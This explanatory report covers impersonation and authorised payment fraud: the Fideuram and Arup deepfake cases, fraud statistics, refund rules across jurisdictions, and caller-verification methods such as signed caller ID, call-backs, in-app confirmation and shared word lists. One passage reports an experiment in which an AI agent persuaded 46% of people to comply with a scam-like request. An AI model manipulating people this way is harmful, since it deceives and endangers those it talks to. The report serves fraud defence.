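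Approval from an enrolled device is the best first choice because it is quick and doesn't require anyone to judge a voice. As with a new passkey, an impostor may still persuade Nadia to add his device. Some services link a new device with a short-lived *binding code*, which the user copies from one device to the other. Temoshok and colleagues warn that an attacker may trick the user into entering or revealing the code. They consider a QR code from a trusted source safer because it typically includes the service's web address.

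A company can also limit the damage by opening its applications only to devices it recognises. Health-ISAC's *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* (2026) describes the August attack on ReliaQuest, in which the attacker obtained an employee's login and an approval on the employee's phone. The attacker briefly reached the sign-in dashboard, but device checks blocked access to internal applications. This protection fails if the help desk will also register an impostor's laptop.

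A manager may know Nadia's voice, so a cloned voice could help an impostor here. If the impostor calls the manager first, posing as Nadia, and explains about the lost phone, the manager may confirm the request in good faith. The help desk should take the manager's number from its own records, and the manager should check with Nadia separately before agreeing. For bank customers, the nearest equivalent to a manager is a recovery contact.

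#### Giving the warning time to work

NIST requires services to notify the user of every account recovery at all stored contact addresses except postal ones. If the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter, since an impostor who controls that address could read the warning too. But NIST's recovery rules set no minimum delay before the new authenticator works. At Co-op, the misuse began about an hour after the reset, so a warning read the next morning would have come too late. A 48-hour wait would have given the employee time to object.

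The employer also has to decide who can cancel a pending change. If any enrolled device can cancel it, a thief with Nadia's unlocked phone can keep blocking her recovery. If nobody can, the warning achieves little. A sensible compromise is for the employer to freeze the account when two people dispute the change, then resolve the dispute in person.

Nadia shouldn't have to wait to block the lost phone. NIST asks for only one factor to report a loss, and considers it usually worse to leave a compromised authenticator active than to disable one by mistake. So she can lock out a thief on Friday evening even if she can't regain access to her account until Monday.

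An in-person visit makes voice clones and live face swaps useless, and it prevents one impostor from trying dozens of help desks in a day. HC3 reports that some hospitals already require a visit for resets. Forged documents and dishonest staff remain a risk, and a bank without branches would need a partner to do the check.

#### Keeping a spare authenticator

Temoshok and colleagues advise services to encourage users to keep at least two separate means of authentication. Suppose 50,000 of a bank's customers lose their phones in a year, and each has a spare authenticator. If 5% can't find the spare, 2,500 need account recovery instead of all 50,000. If impostors make another 100 requests, they account for one in 26 requests rather than about one in 500. The bank can then spend nearly 20 times as long on each request without spending more time overall, and its agents have far more reason to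 be suspicious.

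## When the authorised person is deceived into paying

In *authorised payment fraud*, an impostor deceives the genuine account holder or employee into approving a payment, so the impostor doesn't need to take over the account.

Suppose someone gives a company's treasurer a false reason to make a transfer. She signs in with a passkey and approves the payment on a screen that shows the amount and the payee. Every check passes, including dynamic linking, because she is the authorised user, is on her usual device and wants the payment to go through. The bank receives no evidence that the reason is false, and it sees none of the usual signs of a takeover, such as an unfamiliar browser or a newly enrolled phone.

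### The Fideuram fraud

Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. Molesini told the finance department to make the transfers, so nobody had to break into a computer system, as il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) points out.

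Messina's bank owns Fideuram, and Molesini knew the lawyer personally, which made the request more plausible. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) adds that nearly €100 million is a normal sum for this kind of deal and small for a bank that manages €450 billion.

The most detailed account of the Milan court's seizure decree, Williams (2026), *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, comes from a little-known website, so its details need some caution. Williams reports that the first message came from a number Molesini didn't recognise, but that its familiar tone convinced him. The fraudsters also wrote to Fideuram's head of treasury, posing as the bank's chief executive, and told him to expect an urgent and confidential request from Molesini. Molesini's request then seemed to confirm that message. Each man thought he had heard from two separate people, but the same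 fraudsters were behind all of it.

| Step | What made it believable | A check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp message in Messina's name | Familiar tone and references | Molesini rings Messina on the number he already has |
| Call from the "lawyer" | A voice Molesini knew | He rings the law firm's main number |
| Emails with a power of attorney and 11 payment instructions | Headed paper and apparent signatures | Fideuram asks Intesa's legal department whether it issued the document |
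| Message to the head of treasury | It predicted Molesini's request | The head of treasury speaks to his own chief executive |
| Transfers to companies abroad | A genuine order from the chairman | The bank holds large payments to new payees until someone outside the deal has reviewed them |

The secrecy of the supposed deal discouraged all five checks. A bank that wants these checks made must therefore require them even when the chairman says a deal is confidential.

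#### Where the money went

Reports differ on how much of the €95 million was recovered. According to Reuters, authorities recovered roughly €53 million and some €36 million remains missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gives €59 million recovered and €36 million missing. Those figures add up to €95 million, but one of them may have been calculated by subtracting the other from the total.

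The amounts that Williams takes from the decree are more precise, and they are consistent:

| Date of transfers | Number | Sent (€ million) | Returned or frozen (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 and 24 February, to Portugal | 7 | 52.6 | 13.1 | 25% |
| 25 February, to Hong Kong | 4 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 100% |
| Total | 11 | 95.2 | 55.7 | 58% |

That leaves about €39.5 million missing. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Voce falsa dell'AD di Intesa con l'IA* (2026) also gives €39 million, and il Giornale describes the €36 million as a minimum, so €39.5 million is probably the better estimate. The money counted as recovered includes the €13 million in Portugal, which a Milan judge ordered frozen in May.

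Fideuram got back everything it sent on the last day but has traced only a quarter of what it sent on the first two days. The alarm was raised on 25 February, when the Hong Kong transfers were hours old at most and the first Portuguese transfer was two days old. Timing may not be the only reason for the difference, because the money went to different banks in different countries.

The accounts disagree about who raised the alarm. Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram's own controls, while Williams writes that the Portuguese bank, Banco BPI, reported the transfers as suspicious. Both may be true if BPI's warning prompted Fideuram's internal checks.

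Prosecutors are investigating one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli citizen. Williams reports that investigators linked him to at least $4,260, a tiny part of the missing money, and that his role remains unclear. Neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

Milan prosecutors have two further cases of this kind. In one, a manager at another bank allegedly authorised payments of about €24 million in May, and in the other a smaller bank lost about €2 million. According to il Giornale, cloned voices are central to both, and nothing so far connects the three investigations.

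### Arup's video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, all of whom were fake.

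The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts. The South China Morning Post reports that this took a week, whereas Ashraf classifies the victim's decision as same-day. The employee may have agreed to pay on the day of the call and spent the week making the transfers. If so, a single phone call during the several days that followed could have reduced the loss. Dezeen reports that the fraud came to light when he raised the transaction with headquarters. Arup said that none of its internal systems were compromised.

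### What is known about the technology

Arup's case is the better established of the two, and the technology was simpler than the phrase "deepfake video call" suggests. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters found video and audio of their targets on YouTube and recorded the fakes in advance. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that the call involved no dialogue with the victim. He received instructions from a recording, so asking the finance chief a direct question would probably have exposed the fraud.

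It is less clear how much of the picture was synthetic. According to Tech Monitor, a senior officer, Baron Chan, told reporters he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos and used AI to add fake voices, which could mean the footage was real and only the soundtrack was false. But Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup confirmed "fake voices and images were used".

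The claim that the voice in the Fideuram case was cloned comes from press reports. Reuters attributes it to the two unnamed sources and Il Post to an investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera, but neither explains how anyone established that a machine produced the voice. The reports also disagree on whose voice was imitated. Il Fatto Quotidiano's summary names Messina, while Reuters, Il Post and il Giornale say it was the lawyer. None of them says whether the software converted an impostor's speech live or played prepared sentences. A cloned voice is still the most likely explanation, since Molesini knew the lawyer and recognised the voice.

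Fraudsters used this pretext before voice clones were convincing. Williams describes an American case in which criminals posed as executives and persuaded employees to wire money for "secret" takeovers, which led to a 43-month prison sentence in 2018. At Fideuram, the clone made the same kind of story more believable, but the fraudsters still needed forged documents and messages to two people.

Ashraf argues that defenders should focus less on whether a voice or face is fake and more on the conditions under which the victim decides, such as urgency, secrecy and apparent agreement among colleagues. Both cases support this. He also cites an experiment in which an AI agent persuaded 46% of people to comply with a request after about a week of written conversation, while human operators persuaded 18%. The experiment imitated romance scams, so the gap may be smaller in workplace scams, but it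 suggests that AI can build trust without imitating anyone's voice.

### How much money is lost

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. Qasim, in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, reports 22,364 such complaints and losses of $893 million. Americans reported losing more than $20 billion to cybercrime of all kinds, 26% more than in 2024, in more than a million complaints. AI-related cases therefore made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

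Qasim, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, considers the count conservative because it includes only victims who recognised that AI was used and reported it. Barrington and colleagues found that people usually mistake a good voice clone for the real speaker. A victim who never doubts the voice has no reason to mention AI. Victims also can't tell whether criminals used AI to write a message or choose a target.

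The count could therefore fall even as cloned voices deceive more people. Suppose they deceive 1,000 people in one year, and 200 later realise the voice was cloned. If better clones deceive 1,500 people the next year and only 150 realise it, the official count drops by a quarter. Victims may also blame AI for a skilled human mimic, which would inflate the count.

Authorised payment fraud itself is easier to count, since the bank knows who approved the payment. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the industry association UK Finance that put UK losses at just over £450 million in 2024. Losses fell by 2% and cases by 20%, so the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth. These figures cover every kind of deception, with or without AI.

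### What a bank can still do

A bank knows where the money is going and how the payment compares with earlier ones, even though it can't hear what the caller told the customer. It can also delay the payment.

#### Payee-name checks

In a payee-name check, the bank looks up the name on the receiving account and tells the customer whether it matches the name she entered. Major UK banks introduced this in 2020. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer it free of charge before a customer authorises a transfer in euros.

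The check works well against an altered invoice. If Nadia enters her builder's name with a thief's account number, the bank reports a mismatch. The check is much less effective when the impostor also supplies the name. Fideuram's instructions named the companies due to receive the money, so a check on the Portuguese accounts would presumably have shown a match. The European requirement doesn't cover accounts in Hong Kong.

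#### Warnings

A warning gives the customer a chance to reconsider, but the impostor can prepare her for it. A caller who claims to be from the fraud department may say that the bank shows the message to everybody, or that criminals inside the bank will try to block the transfer. Specific warnings are harder to explain away. For example, a warning that the bank never asks customers to move money to a "safe account" contradicts the caller's story.

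Warnings also become less effective with repetition. If Nadia's bank shows one for every new payee, nearly all the warnings she sees will be about genuine payments, and she'll learn to dismiss them. The bank would do better to show warnings only for payments that already look unusual.

#### Payment delays

Jagtiani and colleagues argue that banks should deliberately slow down risky payments, because people need time to notice a fraud. They write that deepfake frauds often finish in under 90 minutes, and that some victims send money within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. The Fideuram and Arup frauds were slower, with transfers taking three days in one case and a week in the other. This strengthens the case for delay, because even these slower frauds succeeded when nobody stopped to check.

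Since October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. During that time, the bank can contact the customer, and the caller has to keep up the deception for longer. The holds also delay honest customers' payments that look suspicious, and a buyer may lose a house if the deposit arrives late.

Delaying every payment might not have prevented Fideuram's loss. If Williams is right that BPI raised the alarm after seeing the transfers arrive, a two-day hold on all of them would have delayed the alarm too. Fideuram could instead have released the first transfer, of €4.98 million, and held the others until it had confirmed the deal with Intesa. If the fraud had been discovered in the meantime, Fideuram would have lost at most €4.98 million instead of €39.5 million.

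#### Behavioural monitoring

Monitoring software scores each payment for fraud risk before the money moves, using signs such as a new payee, an unusual amount or a change in how the customer uses the app. Mastercard sells a system that sends such scores to the paying bank, which can then pause or block the transfer.

Checking the alerts takes a lot of work. Jagtiani and colleagues imagine a regional bank that gets 800 a day, spends 15 minutes on each and finds that 90% are false. Its staff would spend 200 hours a day on alerts, 180 of them on genuine payments. They project that an AI assistant could halve the number needing human review and cut the time for each to nine minutes, reducing the total to 60 hours.

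Adding more models helps less if developers trained them all on the same past frauds, because the models will miss the same new ones. Jagtiani and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between models as a reason to slow the payment and involve a person. That makes sense, but it doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake, as they might when the chairman of a bank that makes large transfers personally orders one.

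The receiving bank often has better evidence, since it can see a new company account receive millions and immediately transfer them out. Qasim notes that US banks may share information about suspected fraud without risking civil liability, though smaller banks complain that larger ones answer urgent requests slowly.

#### Evidence that these measures work

Jagtiani and colleagues link the 20% fall in UK cases to investment in monitoring and intervention. The timing fits, but the totals don't separate the effect of delays from that of payee checks, warnings or changes in criminals' behaviour. Losses barely changed, so these defences may have stopped many small frauds and few large ones.

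Victims cannot rely on recovering the money. Only 22% of organisations in an Association for Financial Professionals survey, cited by Jagtiani and colleagues, recovered at least three-quarters of what they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% in 2023. With help from banks and prosecutors in several countries, Fideuram had 58% of its money returned or frozen, still less than three-quarters.

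### Who bears the loss

Most legal systems require a bank to refund a payment that a thief made without the customer's permission. They differ on whether the bank must refund a payment that the customer was deceived into approving.

The UK has the most generous refund rules. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund victims of authorised payment fraud up to £85,000, with the receiving bank covering half the cost. The rules protect consumers, very small businesses and small charities, but only for payments within the UK. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent unless the customer was vulnerable.

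In the EU, the Parliament and the member states agreed on a new payment services regulation in November 2025. A bank will have to refund a consumer who was deceived by someone posing as that bank, provided the consumer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. The bank will also be liable if it failed to put the required fraud controls in place. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up will have to compensate banks that refunded the victims. These duties will apply only after a transition period.

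Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes a bank pay for a customer's loss if the bank failed to carry out specified duties, such as sending alerts. If the bank met its duties but a phone company didn't, the phone company pays. Otherwise, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers phishing through fake websites and excludes payments that the victim authorised. Victims send the money themselves in a large majority of the scams reported to Singapore's police, so the framework doesn't cover most cases.

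US federal law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. The consumer is generally protected if an impostor obtains her code and makes the transfer himself, but if he persuades her to make it, the law treats the transfer as authorised and gives her no right to a refund. Under state law on business wire transfers, a company likewise bears the loss if its authorised employee ordered the payment.

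Suppose Nadia sends the equivalent of 4,000 euros to an account in her own country:

| Where she banks | The caller posed as her bank | The caller posed as her daughter |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Refund, minus up to £100 | Refund, minus up to £100 |
| EU, once the new regulation applies | Full refund if she reports it | Refund only if the bank neglected required controls |
| Singapore | No refund under the framework | No refund under the framework |
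| US | No federal right to a refund | No federal right to a refund |

The EU's distinction is hard to justify from Nadia's point of view, since a clone of her daughter's voice may be more convincing than a stranger who claims to work for her bank. It makes more sense as a rule about responsibility, because a bank can shape how it contacts its customers but has no influence over how relatives contact them.

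#### Should banks have to pay?

The best argument for reimbursement is that banks can do more about the fraud than their customers can. They decide when to hold a payment, and they open the accounts that receive the money. A bank that bears none of the loss has little financial reason to delay a profitable customer's transfer or look closely at a new account. Splitting the cost between the sending and receiving banks, as the UK does, gives the receiving bank a reason to act too. Reimbursement also spreads across many customers a loss that could ruin one household.

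Critics reply that customers who expect a refund will take less care, and that some will invent frauds or work with the supposed thief. Banks may pass the cost on to everyone, or protect themselves by blocking more payments, including genuine ones. Banks also object to paying for frauds that begin on social media or over the phone, where they have no control.

The worry about carelessness is weaker for good impersonation than for other scams, because taking more care doesn't help much when attentive listeners still mistake a cloned voice for the real one. The exception for gross negligence also covers the worst carelessness. False claims are a more serious problem, since a bank can't easily distinguish a deceived customer from one who is pretending. The objection about social media supports sharing the cost more widely, as the EU plans to do with platforms.

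The UK figures for 2024 can't settle the dispute, because the mandatory rules covered less than three months of that year and many banks had already refunded victims under a voluntary code. A better test would compare fraud in domestic payments, which the rules cover, with fraud in international ones, which they don't, before and after October 2024. Criminals may have moved from one to the other, so the comparison would also have to include the combined total.

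Neither Fideuram nor Arup would qualify for a refund under the consumer rules in any of these places. Large organisations have to bear such losses, recover the money or claim on insurance, so they have the most to gain from checking a request before they pay.

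## Ways to check who is calling or writing

Banks ask customers to prove who they are on almost every call, but customers, employees and relatives rarely have an agreed way to check a caller's identity. Many people judge a caller by what the caller knows, which is poor evidence. *Why scammers pretend to be your bank* (2026), from the Australian bank CommBank, describes callers who recite the first six digits of a customer's card number. Many cards share those digits because they usually identify the bank and card type.

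Better methods exist, but somebody has to set up each of them before the call:

| Method | What a successful check proves | Who sets it up | A common way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed caller ID | A phone company vouches for the number | Phone companies | The impostor calls from a number of their own |
| Call-back | Somebody answers calls to a known number | Whoever recorded the number earlier | The impostor supplied or diverted the number |
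| In-app confirmation | The bank is on a call with this customer | The bank, through its app | The customer doesn't look, or believes an excuse |
| Code word | The speaker knows a secret | The two people, ideally in person | Somebody overhears, forgets or reveals it |
| Wallet credential | Its holder approved a request for identity details | A government or other issuer, and the holder | The approval isn't tied to the phone call |

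### Caller ID and signed caller ID

Ordinary caller ID displays whatever number the calling side supplies. With internet calling software, a fraudster can supply somebody else's number, a trick known as *spoofing*.

STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards that phone companies use mainly in the United States and Canada, should make spoofing harder. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement of the calling number, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature. The statement also gives one of three *attestation levels*, which *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) defines:

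| Level | What the signing company confirms |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows who the customer is and that they may use this number |
| B (partial) | It knows who the customer is, but not whether they may use this number |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network |

A fraudster who rents a number and calls Nadia, claiming to be from her bank, can get an A-level attestation because the number is his and the signature doesn't cover what he tells her. Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *BVI* that the signature concerns a phone number and not the organisation the caller claims to represent. A thief using a colleague's unlocked phone would also get an A, and so could an impostor who has taken over a number with a SIM swap.

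Many calls carry no signature because older phone links that don't use internet technology drop it. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, 30.1% of calls arrived signed at level A, 3.3% at level B and 8.3% at level C, leaving about 58% unsigned. TNS (2025) reports that 84% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed and verified in the first half of 2025, so most unsigned calls probably involve smaller companies and older equipment. TransNexus and TNS both sell services to phone carriers.

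*Robocalls* (2026) cites research on why STIR/SHAKEN failed to reduce the number of automated calls. This could happen even if it stopped spoofing, because nuisance callers can switch to rented numbers. But *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it hasn't meaningfully curbed spoofing either, and TNS reports less assurance that even A-level calls are legitimate.

An attestation's reliability depends on the company that chooses the level. Under a US rule published in the Federal Register (2025), a company with a duty to sign calls must choose the level itself and sign with its own certificate, even if it hires someone else to do the technical work. The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, has since proposed adding the three levels to its rules, with requirements for each. Stricter rules would make an A-level attestation better evidence about the number but would not identify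 the speaker.

#### Checking with the phone that owns the number

Android phones can now check whether a call really comes from the familiar number it shows, without relying on the phone companies. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes the feature, which Google began to release in June. When Nadia's mother calls, her phone also sends an encrypted confirmation to Nadia's phone. If a call shows her mother's number but no confirmation arrives, Nadia's phone queries her mother's phone. If the reply is that no call is in progress, Nadia sees a warning to hang up.

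The check works only if both people have Google's phone app. It doesn't detect an impostor who calls from an unknown number and claims to have lost their phone. Google hasn't said how many fake calls the check misses or how many genuine ones it flags.

#### Sender names on text messages

Since 1 July 2026, Australian phone companies have had to replace any unregistered sender name on a text with the word "Unverified" and group those messages separately, as Pothapala and colleagues explain. A fraudster can no longer simply type a bank's name into the sender field. The register covers only sender names, so it doesn't apply to texts from ordinary mobile numbers or to WhatsApp messages like the one that began the Fideuram fraud.

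### Call-backs

In a call-back, the person who received the call hangs up and dials a number that they already had or can find independently. For example, a bank customer can dial the number on their bank card and ask whether the bank called them. Xavier (2025) argues in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* that an attacker then has to compromise two channels at once. This is true only if the number comes from a record that the impostor couldn't influence.

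Some scams depend on victims calling back. Criminals text or email a phone number, and CommBank reports that people who ring it hear hold music and a menu that imitate a real call centre. The Australian Federal Police's *Banks don't rush, scammers do* describes a woman who received an automated call about a A$3,890 card payment for train tickets. She pressed 2 to reject the payment, and the person who answered told her to ring the bank's fraud section and gave her a mobile number. She rang it and moved A$156,000 into "safe" accounts that belonged to the criminals.

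A short, well-known number saves customers from having to look up the right one. In the UK, they can dial 159, a service introduced in 2021, to reach their own bank. Which?'s *Monzo customers can now check if they're on the phone* reported 16 participating banks.

#### Diverted calls

If a fraudster has taken over a customer's phone number or set up call forwarding with the operator, a bank that calls the number to confirm a payment will reach the fraudster, who will confirm it. The bank can ask the operator about recent SIM changes and forwarding, or call a second number that it has had on file for months.

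Nadia can reach an impostor even when she calls the bank herself. Malware that has taken over her phone's calling function can connect her to the impostor while the screen shows the bank's real number. On some landlines, the connection stays open until the original caller hangs up, so an impostor can stay on the line, play a dialling tone and wait for her to "ring the bank". Using a different phone avoids both problems.

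A call-back also has to come before the victim gives anything away. In another case from the Australian police, a business customer grew suspicious because the hold music differed from the bank's usual tune, hung up and rang the bank's main number, but A$197,000 had already gone.

#### An automatic call-back

A prototype called CIV automates the call-back. The recipient's side places a second call to the displayed number and sends a random challenge, which the caller's side must return. The challenge goes to the number's real owner, so a spoofer never receives it. On internet-calling systems, *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) measured average delays of 4.7 to 6.8 seconds. The fastest version returned the answer as keypad tones over the original call, while the slowest had to set up another call. These delays are short enough for everyday use, but CIV, like a manual call-back, fails if the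 number has been diverted.

### Confirmation in the bank's app

A bank knows which customers its staff are talking to, and it can show this in an app that the customer already uses. Monzo, a British bank, connected its phone system to its app to do this (Google, 2024). When a customer gets a call from someone claiming to be from Monzo, they can open the app and see a banner showing whether a Monzo employee is on the phone with them, so they don't have to judge whether the number or voice is genuine.

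Several other companies offer something similar:

| Company | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| Barclays, UK (since 2018) | A notification to log in, then the employee's name |
| Commonwealth Bank, Australia | A notification, then a request to confirm the call |
| ASB, New Zealand | A "Caller Check" inside the app, which the customer can ask the caller to send |
| Klarna, worldwide | Whether a call really comes from Klarna |

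Klarna, a payments company, introduced its call verification check in November 2026, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Klarna führt weltweite Anrufverifizierung gegen Telefonbetrug ein* (2026). The Indonesian bank BCA added a feature against phone fraud to its two apps the same month, according to Prayoga's *Cegah Penipuan Via Telepon, Bank Hadirkan Teknologi Deteksi Panggilan di Mobile Banking* (2026).

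These checks help only if the customer remembers to use them. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes an automatic check that began with Revolut, Itaú and Nubank. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app and ends the call if the bank isn't making one. A bank can also list numbers it never calls from, and the phone ends any call that shows one of them.

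Google's two descriptions differ on what happens when the check gives no clear answer. In the announcement, the phone hangs up if the app confirms that there is no call. In Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, it hangs up if the bank can't confirm that the call is genuine, so a fault at the bank could cut off real calls. Either way, an impostor who calls from a number unconnected with the bank avoids the check.

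#### Excuses and missing apps

An impostor who can't produce a confirmation will offer an excuse. Monzo's *Making it clear when we’re on a call with you* (2023) warns of callers who blame a technical fault or claim to belong to a specialist team that the app doesn't show. Monzo tells customers to hang up, without exception, if the app shows no call. If their phone is offline, they should refuse to talk to anyone claiming to be from Monzo until it reconnects. The bank also never calls without first arranging it in the app's chat, so any unexpected call is suspect.

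CommBank's *What is CallerCheck?* says the bank uses its standard identification process for customers without a recent version of the app. Some fallback is necessary because not everybody has a smartphone, but it gives an impostor a plausible reason to skip the check. ASB's rule is stricter and safer. Its *What is Caller Check?* tells customers to hang up and ring a publicly listed number if the check doesn't appear.

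#### A real prompt for the wrong call

The Australian police describe scammers who work in pairs. One calls the bank and pretends to be the victim, while the other calls the victim and pretends to be the bank. Each passes security checks using what the other learns.

Scammers could in principle use this technique to misuse a genuine app confirmation. The scammer on the line to the bank triggers a real notification on Nadia's phone, and the scammer talking to Nadia offers it as proof that the call is genuine. The police don't report this happening with CallerCheck, and its wording offers some protection. When the bank receives a call that appears to be from a customer, the app asks her to confirm that she made a call. Nadia received a call, so the right answer is no, but someone who is frightened and listening to instructions may well press yes.

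The bank could show much more prominently who called whom, and show a positive result only when its own staff dialled the number it holds for the customer. If a CommBank customer correctly answers no, the bank locks her online access as a precaution, so even a failed attack inconveniences her.

There is little evidence that in-app confirmation reduces losses. Monzo said it received about 700 fraud reports a month through its call status feature in 2023. That shows people used the feature, but some of them would presumably have hung up anyway, and the figure leaves out customers who never opened the app. A randomised trial of a prominent banner would give better evidence.

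### Code words and shared questions

Relatives have no equivalent of a bank's app for confirming a call, so a common suggestion is to agree on a *code word* that only the family knows. It works even against a perfect voice clone, because copying a voice doesn't reveal the word. There seem to be no published trials of how often families remember their word or use it under stress, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

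A single word has four weaknesses:

- **Reuse.** Once the daughter has said the word on one call, anyone who heard that call can use it on the next.
- **Overhearing.** The listener may be a stranger on a train, or malware on either phone.
- **Forgetting.** A daughter who has just had a real accident may not remember a word that the family chose three years ago.
- **Disclosure under pressure.** An impostor can sob "I can't think, was it the one about the boat?" and a worried father may supply the rest.

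Shared questions have the same problems, and their answers are often easier to find. The name of a first pet, for example, may be on social media. Asking about a detail from last Sunday's lunch is better, provided nobody posted it.

#### Proving knowledge without saying the whole secret

A family can reduce these risks with a list of 12 random words, numbered and kept on paper by each person. Suppose a woman who sounds like his daughter calls Nadia's father:

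1. He asks for words 3 and 8. He gives no hints and reveals no words himself.
2. If she answers correctly, she asks him for words 5 and 11.
3. Both cross out all four words and never use them again.

Both people have now proved that they have the list, and an eavesdropper has learned nothing that will work next time. If the family drew the words at random from a list of 2,000, an impostor would have a one in four million chance of guessing two. However, 12 words last for only three calls, and people have to keep the paper within reach but out of sight.

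The person who receives the call must always ask first. Otherwise, an impostor could ring the daughter, pose as her father, get words 3 and 8 from her and then ring the father. The rule also stops two impostors who ring father and daughter at the same time and pass questions between them, because father and daughter each wait for the other to answer first. It fails if the father or daughter has dialled a number that the impostor supplied, because that person is now the caller and expects to answer.

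A wrong answer doesn't prove fraud, since a genuine caller may have lost the list. The father should then ring his daughter's usual number or someone who is with her.

#### Letting the phones exchange the secret

CallShield automates a similar exchange. Two phones share a secret key in advance. During a call, the recipient's phone sends a random challenge, and the caller's phone returns a keyed hash of it, calculated much as in HOTP. The phones send both messages as faint changes to the sound of the call, so the system needs no internet connection or help from phone companies.

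The method is slow because it sends one bit per 40-millisecond slice of speech, or 25 bits a second. With error correction, the challenge and the response are 511 bits each, so sending those two messages alone takes about 41 seconds. Rabhi and colleagues measured an average of 63 seconds for the whole exchange and a maximum of 106.

| Condition | Success at first attempt | Success after retries with a stronger signal |
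|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 86% | 99.2% |
| High frequencies removed | 70% | 98.2% |
| Only a middle band of frequencies kept | 62% | 95% |

No caller without the key passed, but some genuine callers failed, which matters more in practice. A bank that made 10,000 calls a day would fail to verify itself on about 80 of them with clean audio, and on about 500 under the worst of these conditions. The experiment used recorded telephone conversations and a simulated line, so results might be worse on a live mobile network.

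A minute is also a long time in a scam call, because the recipient would have to avoid discussing anything important until the check finished. CallShield proves only the caller's identity to the recipient, whereas the word list lets each person check the other.

### Signed digital identity

A *digital identity wallet* is a phone app that holds *credentials*, which are statements signed by an issuer such as a government. A mobile driving licence is one example. The bank could use a credential during a call in four steps:

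1. It sends a request with a random challenge to Nadia's phone, through its app or website.
2. Her wallet shows who is asking and which details they want.
3. She unlocks the wallet and approves, and the phone signs the challenge.
4. The bank checks the issuer's signature on the credential and the phone's signature on the challenge.

This mainly proves Nadia's identity to the bank. The second step can also give her evidence about the bank, because the EU's rules require organisations to register before they request data from a wallet. But nothing in the exchange refers to the phone call, so an impostor talking to both Nadia and her bank could persuade her to approve the bank's genuine request, just as they could with an app notification.

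#### What wallets support at the end of 2026

EU law gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer residents a digital identity wallet, and using one is voluntary. Banks therefore can't yet assume that a customer has one. The standards for mobile driving licences cover presenting a licence in person over a short-range connection or to a website. They don't define a way to present it in a voice call, so a bank that wants to check a licence during a call has to send the customer to an app or web page.

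W3C's interface for requesting credentials through a browser is also still changing. *Clear Human Web* (2026) lists it in its references as a working draft as of 29 October 2026, though Google's Chrome browser already supports it.

Digital identity wallets are even less useful for checking that a caller is a relative. A digital driving licence shows a legal name and a photograph, but it doesn't show a father that the caller is his daughter, and he would need software to check the licence's digital signature.

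#### The privacy cost

A licence can reveal a full name, date of birth and licence number to a bank that needs to know only whether this is the same customer as before. Wallets can limit this by sharing only selected details. Even then, a credential with an ordinary signature can contain the same unique values each time, so two organisations that compare records can tell they dealt with the same person. Issuing many single-use copies of the credential avoids this.

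Stronger cryptographic tools let someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without leaving a trace that links one use to another. Slamanig (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, notes that researchers have studied these tools for decades but few services use them, and discusses the EU wallet as an example of the obstacles to adoption.

For an existing customer, an approval in the bank's own app proves nearly as much as a licence shown from a digital wallet, and reveals less. A wallet is more useful when the bank has nothing else to rely on, for instance when a customer has lost every enrolled device and has put the wallet on a new phone. People who get used to showing a licence during phone calls may show it to an impostor.

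#### A credential for the organisation

Pothapala and colleagues reverse the usual roles in a prototype called BVI, in which the bank presents a credential and the customer's phone checks it. The phone sends a random challenge, and the bank signs it together with the time and an identifier for the line it's calling on. The phone then looks up the bank's public key and approved numbers in a public record and runs 11 checks. The customer doesn't need earlier contact with the caller or a secret shared with the bank.

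The check can have results other than pass or fail. If the bank's credential has only expired, the phone doesn't show the "verified" mark, but it doesn't flag the call as fraud either. If the phone can't check whether the bank has withdrawn the credential, it notifies the user.

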